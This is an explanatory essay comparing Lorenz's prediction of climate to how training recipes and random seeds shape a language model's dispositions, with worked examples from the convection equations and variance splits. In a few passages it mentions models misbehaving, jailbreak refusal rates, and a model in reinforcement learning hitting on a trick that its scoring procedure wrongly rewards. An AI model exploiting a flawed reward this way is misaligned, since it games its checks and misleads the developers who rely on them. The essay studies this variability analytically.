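# Do training data and objectives fix an AI model's dispositions, or does the particular training run? Lorenz's two kinds of prediction applied to trained models

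## What are Lorenz's two kinds of prediction, and how is a language model trained?

Edward Lorenz (1917–2008) was an American meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the founders of chaos theory. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), a paper for an international conference on climate modelling, he distinguished two kinds of climatic prediction. In a prediction of the first kind, a forecaster starts from the present climate and works out how it will develop. In a prediction of the second kind, the forecaster works out how the climate would differ under a different outside influence, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air.

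Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make a language model by running a training procedure over a very large body of text. The finished model has dispositions, which are its probabilities of behaving in a given way in a given kind of situation, such as refusing a request for bomb-making instructions or agreeing with a user who is wrong. How far do the training data and objective determine these probabilities? If they determine them completely, two runs of the same procedure will produce models that behave alike, and a developer can learn about the next model from the last one. If chance events within a particular run determine them, someone has to examine each model individually. We can state these alternatives exactly in Lorenz's terms, although he wrote about air and oceans, and applying his terms to models takes some work.

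### Why day-to-day forecasts run out

The atmosphere is unstable to small disturbances, so two almost identical atmospheres that obey the same physical laws will in time evolve into widely different states. No network of instruments can tell two such atmospheres apart, so no forecaster can know which of the later states will follow. Lorenz attributed most of this instability to advection, the transport of the air's properties by the air's own motion. An error in the wind carries heat and moisture to the wrong place, where they then alter the wind.

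Meteorologists had measured the growth of such errors by running a simulation twice from slightly different starting states and comparing the results. The difference doubled about every four days in the simplest models and every two to four days in large simulations of the global atmosphere, so doubling the accuracy of an instrument extends the forecast by only a few days. Even perfect measurement of the large weather systems would help only briefly, because errors in motions too small for a model to resolve reach their full size within a fraction of a day and spread to the larger ones. After about a day, these errors amount to roughly one degree of temperature and one metre per second of wind, and they then double every three days. At that rate one degree would become sixteen after twelve days, but in practice the growth slows as the forecast approaches the quality of a realistic weather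 map picked at random.

Lorenz concluded that forecasts of day-to-day weather have an absolute limit of a few weeks. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Intraseasonal to Interannual Climate Prediction and Predictability* (2010) gives his earlier estimate, from 1965, as about two weeks. The limit does not apply to the regular cycles of day and year, so anyone can safely forecast that a July in Stockholm ten years from now will be warmer than the January before it.

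### Predictions of climate, of the first and the second kind

Lorenz treated climate as the set of statistics of many states of the atmosphere, such as averages, ranges and frequencies. Over an infinite time these statistics cannot change, so there is nothing to forecast. He therefore took them over a long but finite span, such as a decade or a century. Prediction of the first kind is forecasting how they change as the span moves forward. Examples include predicting whether next winter will be colder than normal on the whole, or whether the next century will be colder than this one.

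Such questions can have answers long after the daily forecast has failed, because predicting them depends on how slowly large errors approach their final size, whereas the daily forecast depends on how fast small errors grow. How far ahead prediction is possible also depends on what is being predicted. Lorenz thought it conceivable that annual averages are predictable two years ahead but not ten, while ten-year averages are predictable twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

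Some of this long-range skill would come from parts of the system that change slowly. Sea surface temperature changes more slowly than the weather above it. If average weather differs between patterns of sea temperature, a forecaster can use today's pattern to predict the average weather for as long as that pattern lasts. Ice sheets are the extreme case. A forecaster who knows only their present state and how slowly they change can predict with near certainty that the next century will not be an ice age.

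Prediction of the second kind leaves out the order in which states occur. Lorenz's example was the effect of doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide, which a modeller finds by comparing weather statistics at the present concentration with those at twice that concentration. The result is conditional, and becomes a prediction of the first kind only when somebody adds a forecast that the concentration will double. It is also meaningful when the statistics cover an infinite time. Lorenz did not consider the second kind more desirable than the first. People facing a century of rising carbon dioxide would want to know what that century will be like, including the changes that would have happened anyway, and he expected them to settle for the second kind because they lacked the skill for the first.

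The outside influence in a prediction of the second kind is called the forcing. What counts as forcing depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem. Sea temperature both influences the weather and responds to it, so it is part of the system. But a modeller can prescribe a pattern of sea temperatures that the weather cannot change, and ask what weather goes with it. Sea temperature is then a forcing, and the question is one of the second kind.

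Popular accounts usually shorten this to the slogan that weather is an initial-value problem and climate a boundary-value problem. This means that a weather forecast needs the starting state, while a climate forecast needs only the conditions that act from outside. Mass (2022), in *How can we predict the climate 50 years from now ...*, is more careful, calling climate "predominantly" a boundary-value problem. RealClimate (2005), a blog on climate science, compares weather forecasting to guessing where the next bubble will rise in a pot of boiling water, and climate forecasting to stating that the water is at 100°C under normal pressure.

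The slogan correctly explains why chaos in the weather does not rule out a science of climate, but it summarizes Lorenz poorly. For him, both kinds of prediction concern climate, and the first kind includes predicting the average of the coming season. Such an average can depend on the present state, just as the average temperature of a pot of water over its first five minutes on the stove depends on how warm the water was at the start. By extension, an ordinary weather forecast is also a prediction of the first kind, since it follows a system forward from a known present.

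### One climate or several

Lorenz called a system transitive if, under forcing that never changes, it has a single stable set of long-run statistics, and intransitive if it has two or more. Chance may determine which set of statistics, or climate, an intransitive system ends up with. He had used these terms since his 1968 paper "Climatic Determinism", which questioned the common assumption that the laws of physics determine a unique climate. Science of Doom's *Ghosts of Climates Past* (2013) reprints the abstract.

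An almost intransitive system falls between the two. It is strictly transitive, but its statistics look like those of one climate for a long spell and then like those of another. Iowa State University's *Climate Predictability* quotes Lorenz's 1970 description, in which the system changes more or less abruptly from one mode of behaviour to the other. An observer who watches for less than one spell cannot tell such a system from an intransitive one. Lorenz preferred to reserve the term for systems with no obvious reason to change slowly, which excludes fluctuations that merely follow a slowly changing ocean.

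Researchers found both transitive and intransitive behaviour in the "dishpan" experiments, where they rotated a basin of water heated near the rim and cooled near the centre as a crude imitation of the atmosphere between equator and pole. In 1975 Lorenz left open whether the Earth's climate is transitive or intransitive, but mentioned a conjecture that it is almost intransitive, with glacial and interglacial periods as its two climates.

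Lorenz later leaned against full intransitivity. In *Can chaos and intransitivity lead to interannual variability?* (1990), he built a very small model of the atmosphere that was intransitive under perpetual summer. Its westerly winds oscillated either weakly or strongly, and stayed that way. Under perpetual winter the model was chaotic. When he let the seasons alternate, some summers had weak oscillations and others had strong ones, because the chaotic winter broke up whichever pattern the previous summer had established. Changes in forcing can therefore erase a pattern that would have lasted forever under constant forcing.

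Lorenz concluded from these ideas that the easier a climate is to predict in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second, which he called "perhaps unexpected". If a forecaster can foresee that the coming decades will depart from the normal in a known direction, those decades are unrepresentative of the long run. A modeller who wants to know how doubled carbon dioxide changes the long-run statistics has to estimate them from a simulation of finite length. If the simulated century falls within one spell of an almost intransitive system, the modeller may mistake the spell for an effect of the carbon dioxide, or may miss a real effect because an opposite spell cancelled it.

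The remedy is to simulate for longer than predictability of the first kind lasts. This was hardly practical in 1975, because the large models ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time, so a thousand simulated years would have taken ten years of computing. Lorenz distrusted the fast, simple models because their formulas could fail outside the range of the data behind them. A modeller can remove some of the slow variation by holding sea temperatures fixed, but almost intransitivity is harder to remove. Even an endless simulation of a fully intransitive system shows only one of the possible climates and gives no sign of the others, so the modeller has to run more simulations from other starting states and compare the results.

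### A worked example in three equations

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced a layer of fluid heated from below to three equations, which are small enough to show all of this in numbers:

dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = rx − y − xz,  dz/dt = xy − bz.

The variable x is the strength of the rolling motion, and its sign gives the direction in which the fluid rolls. The variable y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The forcing, r, is how strongly the layer is heated relative to the point at which rolling begins. The constant σ describes the fluid, and b describes the shape of the rolls. Lorenz used σ = 10 and b = 8/3 (many later authors write β for b).

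In a steady state, all three rates of change are zero. The first equation then gives x = y. Putting this into the second gives either x = 0, which is the fluid at rest, or z = r − 1. In the second case, the third equation gives x² = bz, so x = ±√(b(r − 1)). For every r above 1, there are therefore two states of steady rolling, one in each direction, with the same z. They are stable while r is below σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1), which comes to 470/19, or about 24.74.

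Lorenz chose r = 28, just above this threshold. The steady states lie at x = ±8.49 and z = 27, and the fluid cannot stay at either. He started close to the state of rest and computed 6,000 steps on a Royal McBee LGP-30, which took about a second per step. By step 85 the fluid was near the steady state with negative x. It oscillated around that state with slowly widening swings until about step 1,650, after which x and y changed sign at irregular intervals. Someone who stopped the computer at step 1,600 would have concluded that the fluid settles into rolling in one direction.

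The sequence of reversals cannot be forecast far ahead. Venturi, in *Lorenz equations*, a set of university course notes, stops a run at r = 28, rounds the state to three decimal places and restarts it, and the new path soon parts from the old. How far ahead a forecast is useful also depends on the starting state. Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of weather and climate*, shows that a cloud of nearby starting points stays together for a while in some regions and scatters quickly in others. The long-run statistics, however, do not depend on the starting point. At r = 28 the system is transitive, with typical trajectories all ending up on the same butterfly-shaped set of states, the Lorenz attractor, and sharing the same averages. The equations do not change if x and y both switch sign, so the long-run average of x must be zero.

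At the lower heating of r = 20, both steady states are stable, and z = 20 − 1 = 19 in each. The formula for x gives √(8/3 × 19) = √50.67, so x is either +7.12 or −7.12. Each trajectory settles at one of these two states, apart from those with exceptional starting points, such as x = y = 0, from which the fluid comes to rest. The system is therefore intransitive, since the forcing determines the long-run values of z and the size of x, but the starting state determines the sign of x.

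A prediction of the second kind is therefore possible for some properties of this system but not for others. If r rises from 20 to 21, we can predict that z will rise from 19 to 20 and the size of x from 7.12 to 7.30 without knowing how the fluid started. We can't predict the direction of rolling from r. We can predict only that, over many runs whose starting states favor neither direction, half will end at each value of x.

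Knowing the starting state may not help much in practice either. The path that Venturi plots for r = 20 wanders chaotically until about time 75, then spirals into one of the steady states. With such wandering, a tiny difference in the starting state can decide which steady state the path reaches. The convection equations are also unusual because their two climates are mirror images and so share many statistics, whereas a glacial and an interglacial climate differ in almost everything a meteorologist would measure.

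### The objection that climate depends on its starting state

Some climate scientists reject the boundary-value half of the slogan. Roger Pielke did so in a letter to the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, *Climate Prediction as an Initial Value Problem* (1998), and Pielke, Liston and Lu argued the case again in a conference paper with the same title. If climate were a boundary-value problem, a simulation would lose all trace of its starting values. But the ocean and the land surface change over the same period as the air and exchange heat and moisture with it, so they are parts of the system and cannot serve as its boundaries. Pielke and his co-authors supported this with a regional climate model in which plants grow in response to temperature and rain. The simulated seasonal weather depended on the initial conditions, and it changed when the land surface could respond. Pielke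 (1999) asked modellers to treat soil moisture, leaf area and land cover as evolving variables on seasonal and longer timescales.

The objection succeeds against the slogan. It is weaker against Lorenz, who had counted the oceans as part of the system and expected them to give some predictability of the first kind. Pielke's inference that climate prediction must have a limit in time also agrees with Lorenz's view that no climate is predictable in this way at infinite range. How long the starting state matters has to be measured, and a simulation of one season cannot show that it still matters after fifty years.

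Reichler and Roads (2003), in *The role of boundary and initial conditions for dynamical seasonal predictability*, varied the atmosphere's starting state and sea temperatures separately to measure how each affects predictability. They simulated three and a half months in each of 22 years, with at least ten runs for every case. One set of runs used informative starting states and average sea temperatures. Another used each year's observed sea temperatures and random starting states. The starting state gave some skill for up to two months. The effect of sea temperatures became detectable after ten days, and in the Northern Hemisphere it took about four weeks to equal that of the starting state.

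The ocean's starting state affects its later state for longer than the atmosphere's does. *Two limits of initial-value decadal predictability in a CGCM* reports a study with a single coupled model of ocean and atmosphere. For about seven years, the ocean's starting state carried more information about the temperature of its upper 300 metres than the changing forcing did. After about a decade, the starting state had no effect.

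Climate scientists can also put the two kinds of predictability on one scale and add them. Write p for the forecast distribution, that is, the probabilities of the various temperatures at a future date given what the forecaster knows about the present. Write q₁ for the climatological distribution at that date, which takes account of the forcing and ignores the present state, and q₀ for the climatological distribution today. The relative entropy D(p‖q) is the average, under p, of log(p/q). It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Now log(p/q₀) = log(p/q₁) + log(q₁/q₀), and averaging p over all the present states that might have occurred gives back q₁. Hence, with averages over those present states,

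average D(p‖q₀) = average D(p‖q₁) + D(q₁‖q₀).

The left side is the total climate predictability. The first term on the right is the value of knowing the present state, and the second is the value of knowing how the forcing has shifted the climate. Suppose that temperatures follow a bell curve, that knowing the present state halves their variance, and that the forcing moves their mean by one standard deviation without changing the spread. With natural logarithms, the first term is then ½ log 2, or about 0.35, and the second is 0.5, for a total of about 0.85.

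As the forecast reaches further ahead, the second term can grow but the first cannot. The first term falls to zero in a transitive system, such as the convection equations at r = 28, but stays above zero at r = 20. If half of all starting states at r = 20 lead to each direction of rolling, knowing the exact starting state gives log 2, or one bit, of information about the sign of x, however far ahead the forecast reaches.

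### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write an answer, a computer picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a disposition has to be a probability of responding in a certain way. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

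Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its task. For text prediction, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was one quarter and 0.69 if it was one half. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the average loss, and calculates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes one gradient step, and goes on to the next batch. Training a large model takes a very large number of these steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced.

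Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus of web pages, books and computer code. The data recipe is this corpus, along with its sources, the developer's filters and the proportions of the mixture. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training shapes how the model responds. Developers often start by training it on examples of good answers, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

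Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, and a scoring procedure assigns each a reward. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Gradient steps then make highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The text the model learns from at this stage therefore depends on what it already tends to write.

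A training run is one complete execution of the procedure, ending in one set of weights. Several steps in a run involve chance, and programmers control most of them with a seed, a number from which the computer generates its supposedly random choices. The seed usually determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Repeating a run with a different seed therefore changes these while keeping the same data and objective.

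Training again with the same seed does not always reproduce a run exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Thousands of processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the small difference carries over into the weights used in the next gradient step.

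## What in training plays the part of forcing, starting state and climate?

A training run repeats the gradient step until the developer stops it, much as Lorenz's computer repeatedly turned the state of a fluid into its state a moment later. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, describe training as a repeated map of this kind in order to study how a tiny change in the weights alters the outcome. If we write the recipe out explicitly, the map is

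wₜ₊₁ = F(wₜ, ξₜ; R).

Here wₜ is the full list of weights after t steps. ξₜ is the set of chance factors at that step, such as which texts are in the batch and how the hardware rounds its sums. R is everything the developer fixes, above all the data recipe and the objective, but also the network's design and settings such as step size.

| Climate | Training |
|---|---|
| Forcing, such as sunlight | The data and objective, R |
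| Starting state | The initial random weights, w₀ |
| Random disturbances | Data order and rounding, ξₜ |
| One day's weather | One response from the finished model |
| Climate of one simulation | The finished model's dispositions |
| Several simulations under the same forcing | Several runs of the same recipe |

The convection equations contain no random disturbances, but Lorenz expected that the first climate models to successfully simulate the start and end of ice ages might have random numbers in their equations.

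In training, it seems to matter little whether randomness comes from the initial weights or the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied each separately and both together in a model with 300 million weights, with five runs for each case. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the variances from the two sources added, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source alone appears to produce nearly the whole spread.

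### One model's responses and many models' dispositions

A disposition is a statistic of a model's responses, so it is easy to confuse variation among one model's responses to the same question with variation in dispositions among models from separate training runs.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases. A tester who samples 1,000 responses will measure this rate with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1000), or 1.3 percentage points. Sampling more responses will reduce the error further, but it won't measure how much the rate varies between training runs. The next run of the same recipe might produce a model that misbehaves in 30% of cases.

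*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its team had overlooked this. They had been ranking recipes by single runs, assuming that a second run would give the same score. They then repeated the training, changing only the seed, and always took the model's most probable next token so that sampling could not affect the answers. The variation between runs was roughly twice the usual error bar for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, which is ±3.4 percentage points and covers only the chance involved in which questions the benchmark includes.

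In Lorenz's terms, a recipe is transitive for a disposition if every run produces a model with the same probability of showing it, and intransitive if that probability differs between runs. Real runs will seldom agree exactly, so a more useful question is how much of the variation comes from the recipe.

### How much of a disposition is forced

The law of total variance answers this. *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* (2025) applies it to noise within training, but it holds for any quantity Y that varies along with some other quantity X:

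Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)],

where E means "average". Let Y be the disposition of a randomly chosen run and X its recipe. The first term on the right is then the variance between the recipes' averages, and the second is the average variance among runs of one recipe. The forced share is the first term divided by the total.

Suppose three runs of recipe A misbehave in 10, 20 and 30% of cases, and three runs of recipe B in 30, 40 and 50%. The recipe averages are 20 and 40%, each 10 points from the overall average of 30%, so the variance between recipes is 100. Within each recipe, the runs lie 10 points below, at and 10 points above that recipe's average, which gives a variance of (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or 66.7. The total variance is 166.7, and the 60% of it that lies between recipes is forced.

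We can apply the law again to include variation among individual responses. Each response either misbehaves or does not, so the variance among responses from a model that misbehaves with probability p is p(1 − p). This averages 0.193 over the six models, or 1,933 in the squared percentage points used above. For single responses, the recipe therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variance, the run for 3%, and chance in sampling for the other 92%. A tester who averages 20 responses per model reduces the sampling term to 97, still nearly as large as the variance between recipes. With 1,000 responses, it falls to about 2.

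Climate scientists have used this three-way split for decades. Zwiers (1995), in *Interannual variability in an ensemble of AMIP climate simulations*, ran a climate model six times with the sea temperatures and sea ice observed from 1979 to 1988. He separated the variation between years into the effects of this forcing, slower processes inside the simulated climate, and weather noise. Most of the potentially predictable variation came from the forcing. Averaging such runs isolates the forced response, but Tippett and Giannini (2006) point out that the single climate people observe also contains internal variability. Similarly, when a company trains one large model and sells it, its customers get the result of a single run rather than the average of many runs of the same recipe.

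The forced share depends on which recipes are compared. If recipe B's runs had misbehaved in 11, 21 and 31% of cases, the share would be 0.4%, although runs of the same recipe would vary no more than before. The share also depends on the property measured. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the seed explained 85.3% of the variance in one measure of unequal performance between ethnic groups, and a design choice about compression explained 8.3%. For gender and age, the same choice explained 87.5% and 90.8%. These figures come from a grid of only three seeds and three settings.

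Estimates from larger experiments are also imprecise. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 49% of the variance in overall refusal rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. Even with 25 recipes, the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

A recipe's average can also describe none of its runs. *The Snowball Earth transition in a climate model with drifting parameters* (2019) simulated 125 copies of a planet under the same change in conditions. The copies divided between two very different climates, so the average temperature almost never occurred in any of them. Similarly, if half of a recipe's runs never misbehave and the other half misbehave in 40% of cases, the average is 20%, as for recipe A, but no run produces a model that misbehaves in 20% of cases.

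### Where the correspondence fails

Lorenz's climate is an average along one trajectory through time. In many physical systems, this average equals the average over an ensemble of separate runs, for almost any starting point. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) defines a "physical measure" by this equality. Training has no such long-run average, because the model is much worse after 1,000 steps than after 100,000, and its weights stop changing when training ends. The statistics of a training recipe must therefore come from separate runs.

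Climate scientists have reached the same position for a climate whose forcing is changing. Vincze, Borcia and Harlander (2017), in *Temperature fluctuations in a changing climate*, used a rotating tank of water much like the dishpan. After a period of constant conditions, they switched off the cooling at the centre to imitate a warming pole, and analysed nine repetitions. In single records, the temperature fluctuations appeared to grow after the change in some runs and shrink in others. The standard deviation across the nine runs at each moment rose from 0.35 to 0.38°C, an increase that could not be detected reliably from any single record. Developers also change the forcing during training when they move from pretraining to post-training, so a definition based on ensembles suits training better than one based on Lorenz's long-run statistics.

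Two runs may differ because the recipe permanently allows both outcomes, or because training stopped before one run reached the state that both would eventually share. This is Lorenz's problem of telling an intransitive system from an almost intransitive one. It matters less for trained models, because people use the model that exists when training stops, even if another trillion tokens would have changed it.

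Developers choose the forcing and can repeat it exactly, so they can train a real ensemble if they can pay for it, whereas there is only one Earth. The concentration of carbon dioxide is a single number that can double, and so is the proportion of computer code in a corpus. But a new source of text or a new scoring procedure isn't an increase or decrease in something used before, so its effects are harder to extrapolate from past changes. Developers also test each model and change the recipe if they dislike the result, so over a series of models the forcing responds to the system.

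The correspondence between data and forcing breaks down within a single reinforcement learning run. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) notes that the data shape the model there, but the model's actions also shape the data. The prompts and the scoring procedure are still outside influences, but the model's own answers are part of the system, as sea temperature is part of the climate.

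Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a trick that the scoring procedure wrongly rewards, and that it writes 10,000 answers before anything else changes that chance. The probability that it never produces the trick is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In the other 63% of runs, the trick appears and is rewarded, which makes it more likely, so the later data contain more of it. Runs with the same recipe can therefore diverge. One reader of a 2022 forum post on path dependence expected this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant differences between future systems.

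A developer can collect a fixed set of answers and train on those, just as a climate modeller can prescribe the sea temperature. The answers then count as forcing again, but the experiment no longer includes the feedback.

### Path dependence

The forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by the AI safety researchers Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. It acknowledges that the term combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

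Some of the claims concern how much finished models differ. Runs with different seeds may end with different behaviour or goals, small changes in the setup may matter, and the resulting models may fall into a few distinct clusters or along a continuous range. Others concern what persists within a run. A model may stay in the cluster it entered early, inspecting it midway may help predict the finished model, the effects of early interventions may last, and circuits (parts of the network that do a particular job) may survive to the end. Another claim is that predicting which of two possible models training will produce requires reasoning through the order in which the model learns things, because no fixed rule, such as "the simplest solution wins", is enough. Hebbar and Hubinger guessed, without offering proof, that a common factor underlies all of these.

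They also suggested a simpler version, which is to ask how well a model midway through its run predicts the finished model, and how well the result of another run with slightly different settings does. Predicting from the midway model is a prediction of the first kind. The other run helps with a prediction of the second kind, because it indicates what the recipe produces whatever the starting state.

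Placing all training on one scale from low to high path dependence assumes that when one of these predictors is good, the other is poor. This resembles Lorenz's conclusion that a climate that is easy to predict in the first sense is hard to predict in the second. Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether the assumption holds, and the convection equations show that it can fail. When r is below 1, the fluid always comes to rest, so both predictors work. At r = 20, if the path is still wandering halfway through, neither the path so far nor another run helps much in predicting the final direction of rolling.

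In the comments under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Robert Kirk argued that path dependence is a property of particular training processes, and that whether training is path-dependent probably has no single answer for all of machine learning. Hubinger agreed. Kirk also observed that it is hard to prove that a training process is not path-dependent, because one would have to show that two models behave alike on practically all inputs. Finding two runs that disagree on one important kind of input is enough to show that it is.

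Another exchange there was about what "sensitive" means. One commenter was willing to bet that most current designs have basically no path dependence, because results replicate so well. Another took the bet and pointed to a small network trained on toy data. Penalizing the size of the network's weights for only about the first 100 steps of training changed the boundary it drew between the classes, and the new boundary lasted for at least 5,000 steps.

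The commenter's general point was that even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same result, a simple intervention could still produce the rare one. Selecting a result that rare takes about 50 bits (log₂ 10¹⁵), which a brief change of objective can supply. A reply accepted this but declined to call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference in normal training.

The disagreement is partly verbal, but sensitivity to seeds and sensitivity to deliberate changes are separate properties. Only seed sensitivity appears in the within-recipe term of the variance formula. The recipe in the commenter's example would come out as almost 100% forced, but it would still be intransitive in Lorenz's sense if the rare outcome, once reached, lasted under the ordinary forcing. A developer who wants to know what a second run would be like needs to measure seed sensitivity. Sensitivity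 to deliberate changes matters more to someone who wants to steer training early, or who fears that a short stretch of bad data will have a lasting effect.

Repeated runs can also miss outcomes far more common than one in 10¹⁵. If a tenth of seeds lead to a different disposition, there is a 35% chance that none of ten runs will show it.

### The view that data decides

James Betker makes the strongest claim for forcing in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023). After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, he found that large image generators of quite different designs produced the same images when trained on the same data for long enough. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", not by its architecture or settings.

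Betker gave no measurements, but we have a good mathematical reason to expect something like this. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token in some context and q the model's probabilities. The expected loss in that context is the entropy of p, which does not depend on the model, plus the relative entropy D(p‖q), which is zero only if q equals p. A model that fully minimizes the loss therefore reproduces the data's probabilities in every context in the data. Two such models would behave identically in those contexts, whatever their seeds.

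The argument does not cover contexts that never occur in the data, where the loss does not constrain q, and it is weak for rare ones. If a kind of situation makes up one millionth of the text, and a model's probabilities there are wrong enough to give a relative entropy of 1, the average loss rises by 0.000001. Changing only the seed moved the loss by about 0.008 in the 300-million-weight runs above. Two models can therefore match the data almost equally well overall and still behave quite differently in the rare situations that concern a safety researcher.

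Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues defend a more careful version. They argue that patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves on new inputs, and that most techniques for steering a model's behaviour work by changing the effective data. They concede that many settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well and still behave differently on other inputs. They use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that weighs a solution's accuracy against its complexity, to explain which of these settings training favours.

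Take a simple solution and a more complex one whose loss is lower by d. Let c be the difference in their complexity, as the theory measures it, and n the number of training examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is

c log n − dn.

With c = 5 and d = 0.01, the odds favour the simple solution by more than 20,000 to 1 at 3,000 examples. They are even at about 4,170, and at 4,500 they favour the accurate solution by about 19 to 1. If the simple solution is a shortcut that only resembles what the developer wanted, training with too little data will probably produce the shortcut, even though the intended behaviour fits the data best.

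The theory describes Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that gradient descent may not find the weights that are most probable under it. But they cite one experiment on small models in which training behaved as the formula would suggest, first approaching a simple general solution and then moving to a complex one that memorized the examples. If training does reach solutions with these probabilities, then near the crossover the data determine only how often each solution appears across runs, and chance determines which one a particular run learns.

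## Do training runs that start differently end in the same place?

Two trained models can match in their weights, in their answers to particular questions, or only in their overall scores. Models with identical weights also match in their answers and scores, but models with different weights can too, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in 100! ways, or about 10¹⁵⁸. A disposition depends only on outputs, so a difference in weights does not prove a difference in dispositions.

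### Changing a single weight

Kwok and colleagues measured how small a difference between two training runs can be and still matter. They worked mainly with small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network from random weights up to a chosen moment, copied it, and added a small random change to the weights of one copy. Both copies then continued training on the same images in the same order, with the same random alterations to those images and the same rounding in the arithmetic. At the end, they compared the two networks. When they left out the added change, the copies finished exactly alike, so any difference came from that change.

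The method goes back to a 2020 paper by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Frankle's team gave the two copies different noise after copying and found that this noise stops driving them apart after an early period. Kwok and colleagues kept the noise identical, so they could try changes much smaller or larger than ordinary noise and tie each change to a single step.

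Their main measure of separation was the loss barrier. Take the weights of the two finished networks, θ and θ′, and blend them in proportions α and 1 − α. The barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [αℓ(θ) + (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)],

where ℓ is the loss on the training data. It measures how much worse a blend performs than the two networks that went into it. Suppose that a model has a single weight w and that its loss is (w² − 1)². The loss is zero at w = −1 and at w = 1, but the halfway blend, w = 0, has a loss of 1, so the barrier between these two solutions is 1. Between w = 0.9 and w = 1.1 the barrier is zero, because both lie in the same valley. Researchers call such a valley a loss basin.

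Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier, even though the change was much smaller than the rounding noise in ordinary hardware. Rounding noise can therefore make even a rerun from an identical seed diverge from the original. The sensitivity fell quickly, and changes made only 0.5% of the way through training led to much lower barriers. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier at all. Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in step size at the start made training more stable but did not remove the early sensitivity.

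The barriers could exist only because the two copies have similar neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues therefore matched the neurons of one copy to those of the other before blending, but the barriers stayed just as high. A better matching method might still lower them. However, the same method does lower barriers between networks that start from different random weights, so Kwok and colleagues think it more likely that the copies had learned different functions. The higher the barrier between two networks, the more their internal signals for the same photographs differed. Yet all the networks had similar accuracy on test photographs, between 88 and 90%.

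### How far this resembles chaos in the weather

Small errors in the atmosphere double at regular intervals. If differences in training grew the same way, an initial difference of size ε would become εe^{λt} after t steps, where λ is the growth rate. A difference ten times smaller would need log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doublings to reach the same size. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either the distance between the weights or the barrier, and the curves for changes of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. They do not know what mechanism produces the growth they observed.

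Networks also differ from the weather in that they become harder to disturb as they train, while a disturbance to the weather has as much effect in one month as in the next. Training is therefore closer to the convection equations at r = 20 than at r = 28, where the chaos never ends. At r = 20, a tiny push can change the final direction of rolling only while the fluid is still moving irregularly.

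Post-training starts from a pretrained network, which is already past the most sensitive period of training. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than random ones. In one test, they pretrained an image network on a collection with 100 classes, then trained two copies of it on CIFAR-10 after changing the weights of one. Changes from 0.001% to 1% of the scale of the initial weights all left the copies' weights between 38 and 42 units apart, but the barrier between them was 0.00, so they were still in the same basin.

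Longer pretraining did not always help. Kwok and colleagues took a language model at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and trained each version further on several tasks. On two tasks that required judging whether one sentence follows from another, the version with the most pretraining gave the highest barriers. When they trained a language model with a billion weights further on mathematics problems, it also became less stable in some cases after longer pretraining. The researchers suspect that a model can fit its pretraining text so closely that it becomes brittle. Each comparison rests on two repetitions, but the results are enough to show that a developer can't assume every post-training run from the same heavily pretrained model will end in the same basin.

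### Why predictions should agree where there is data

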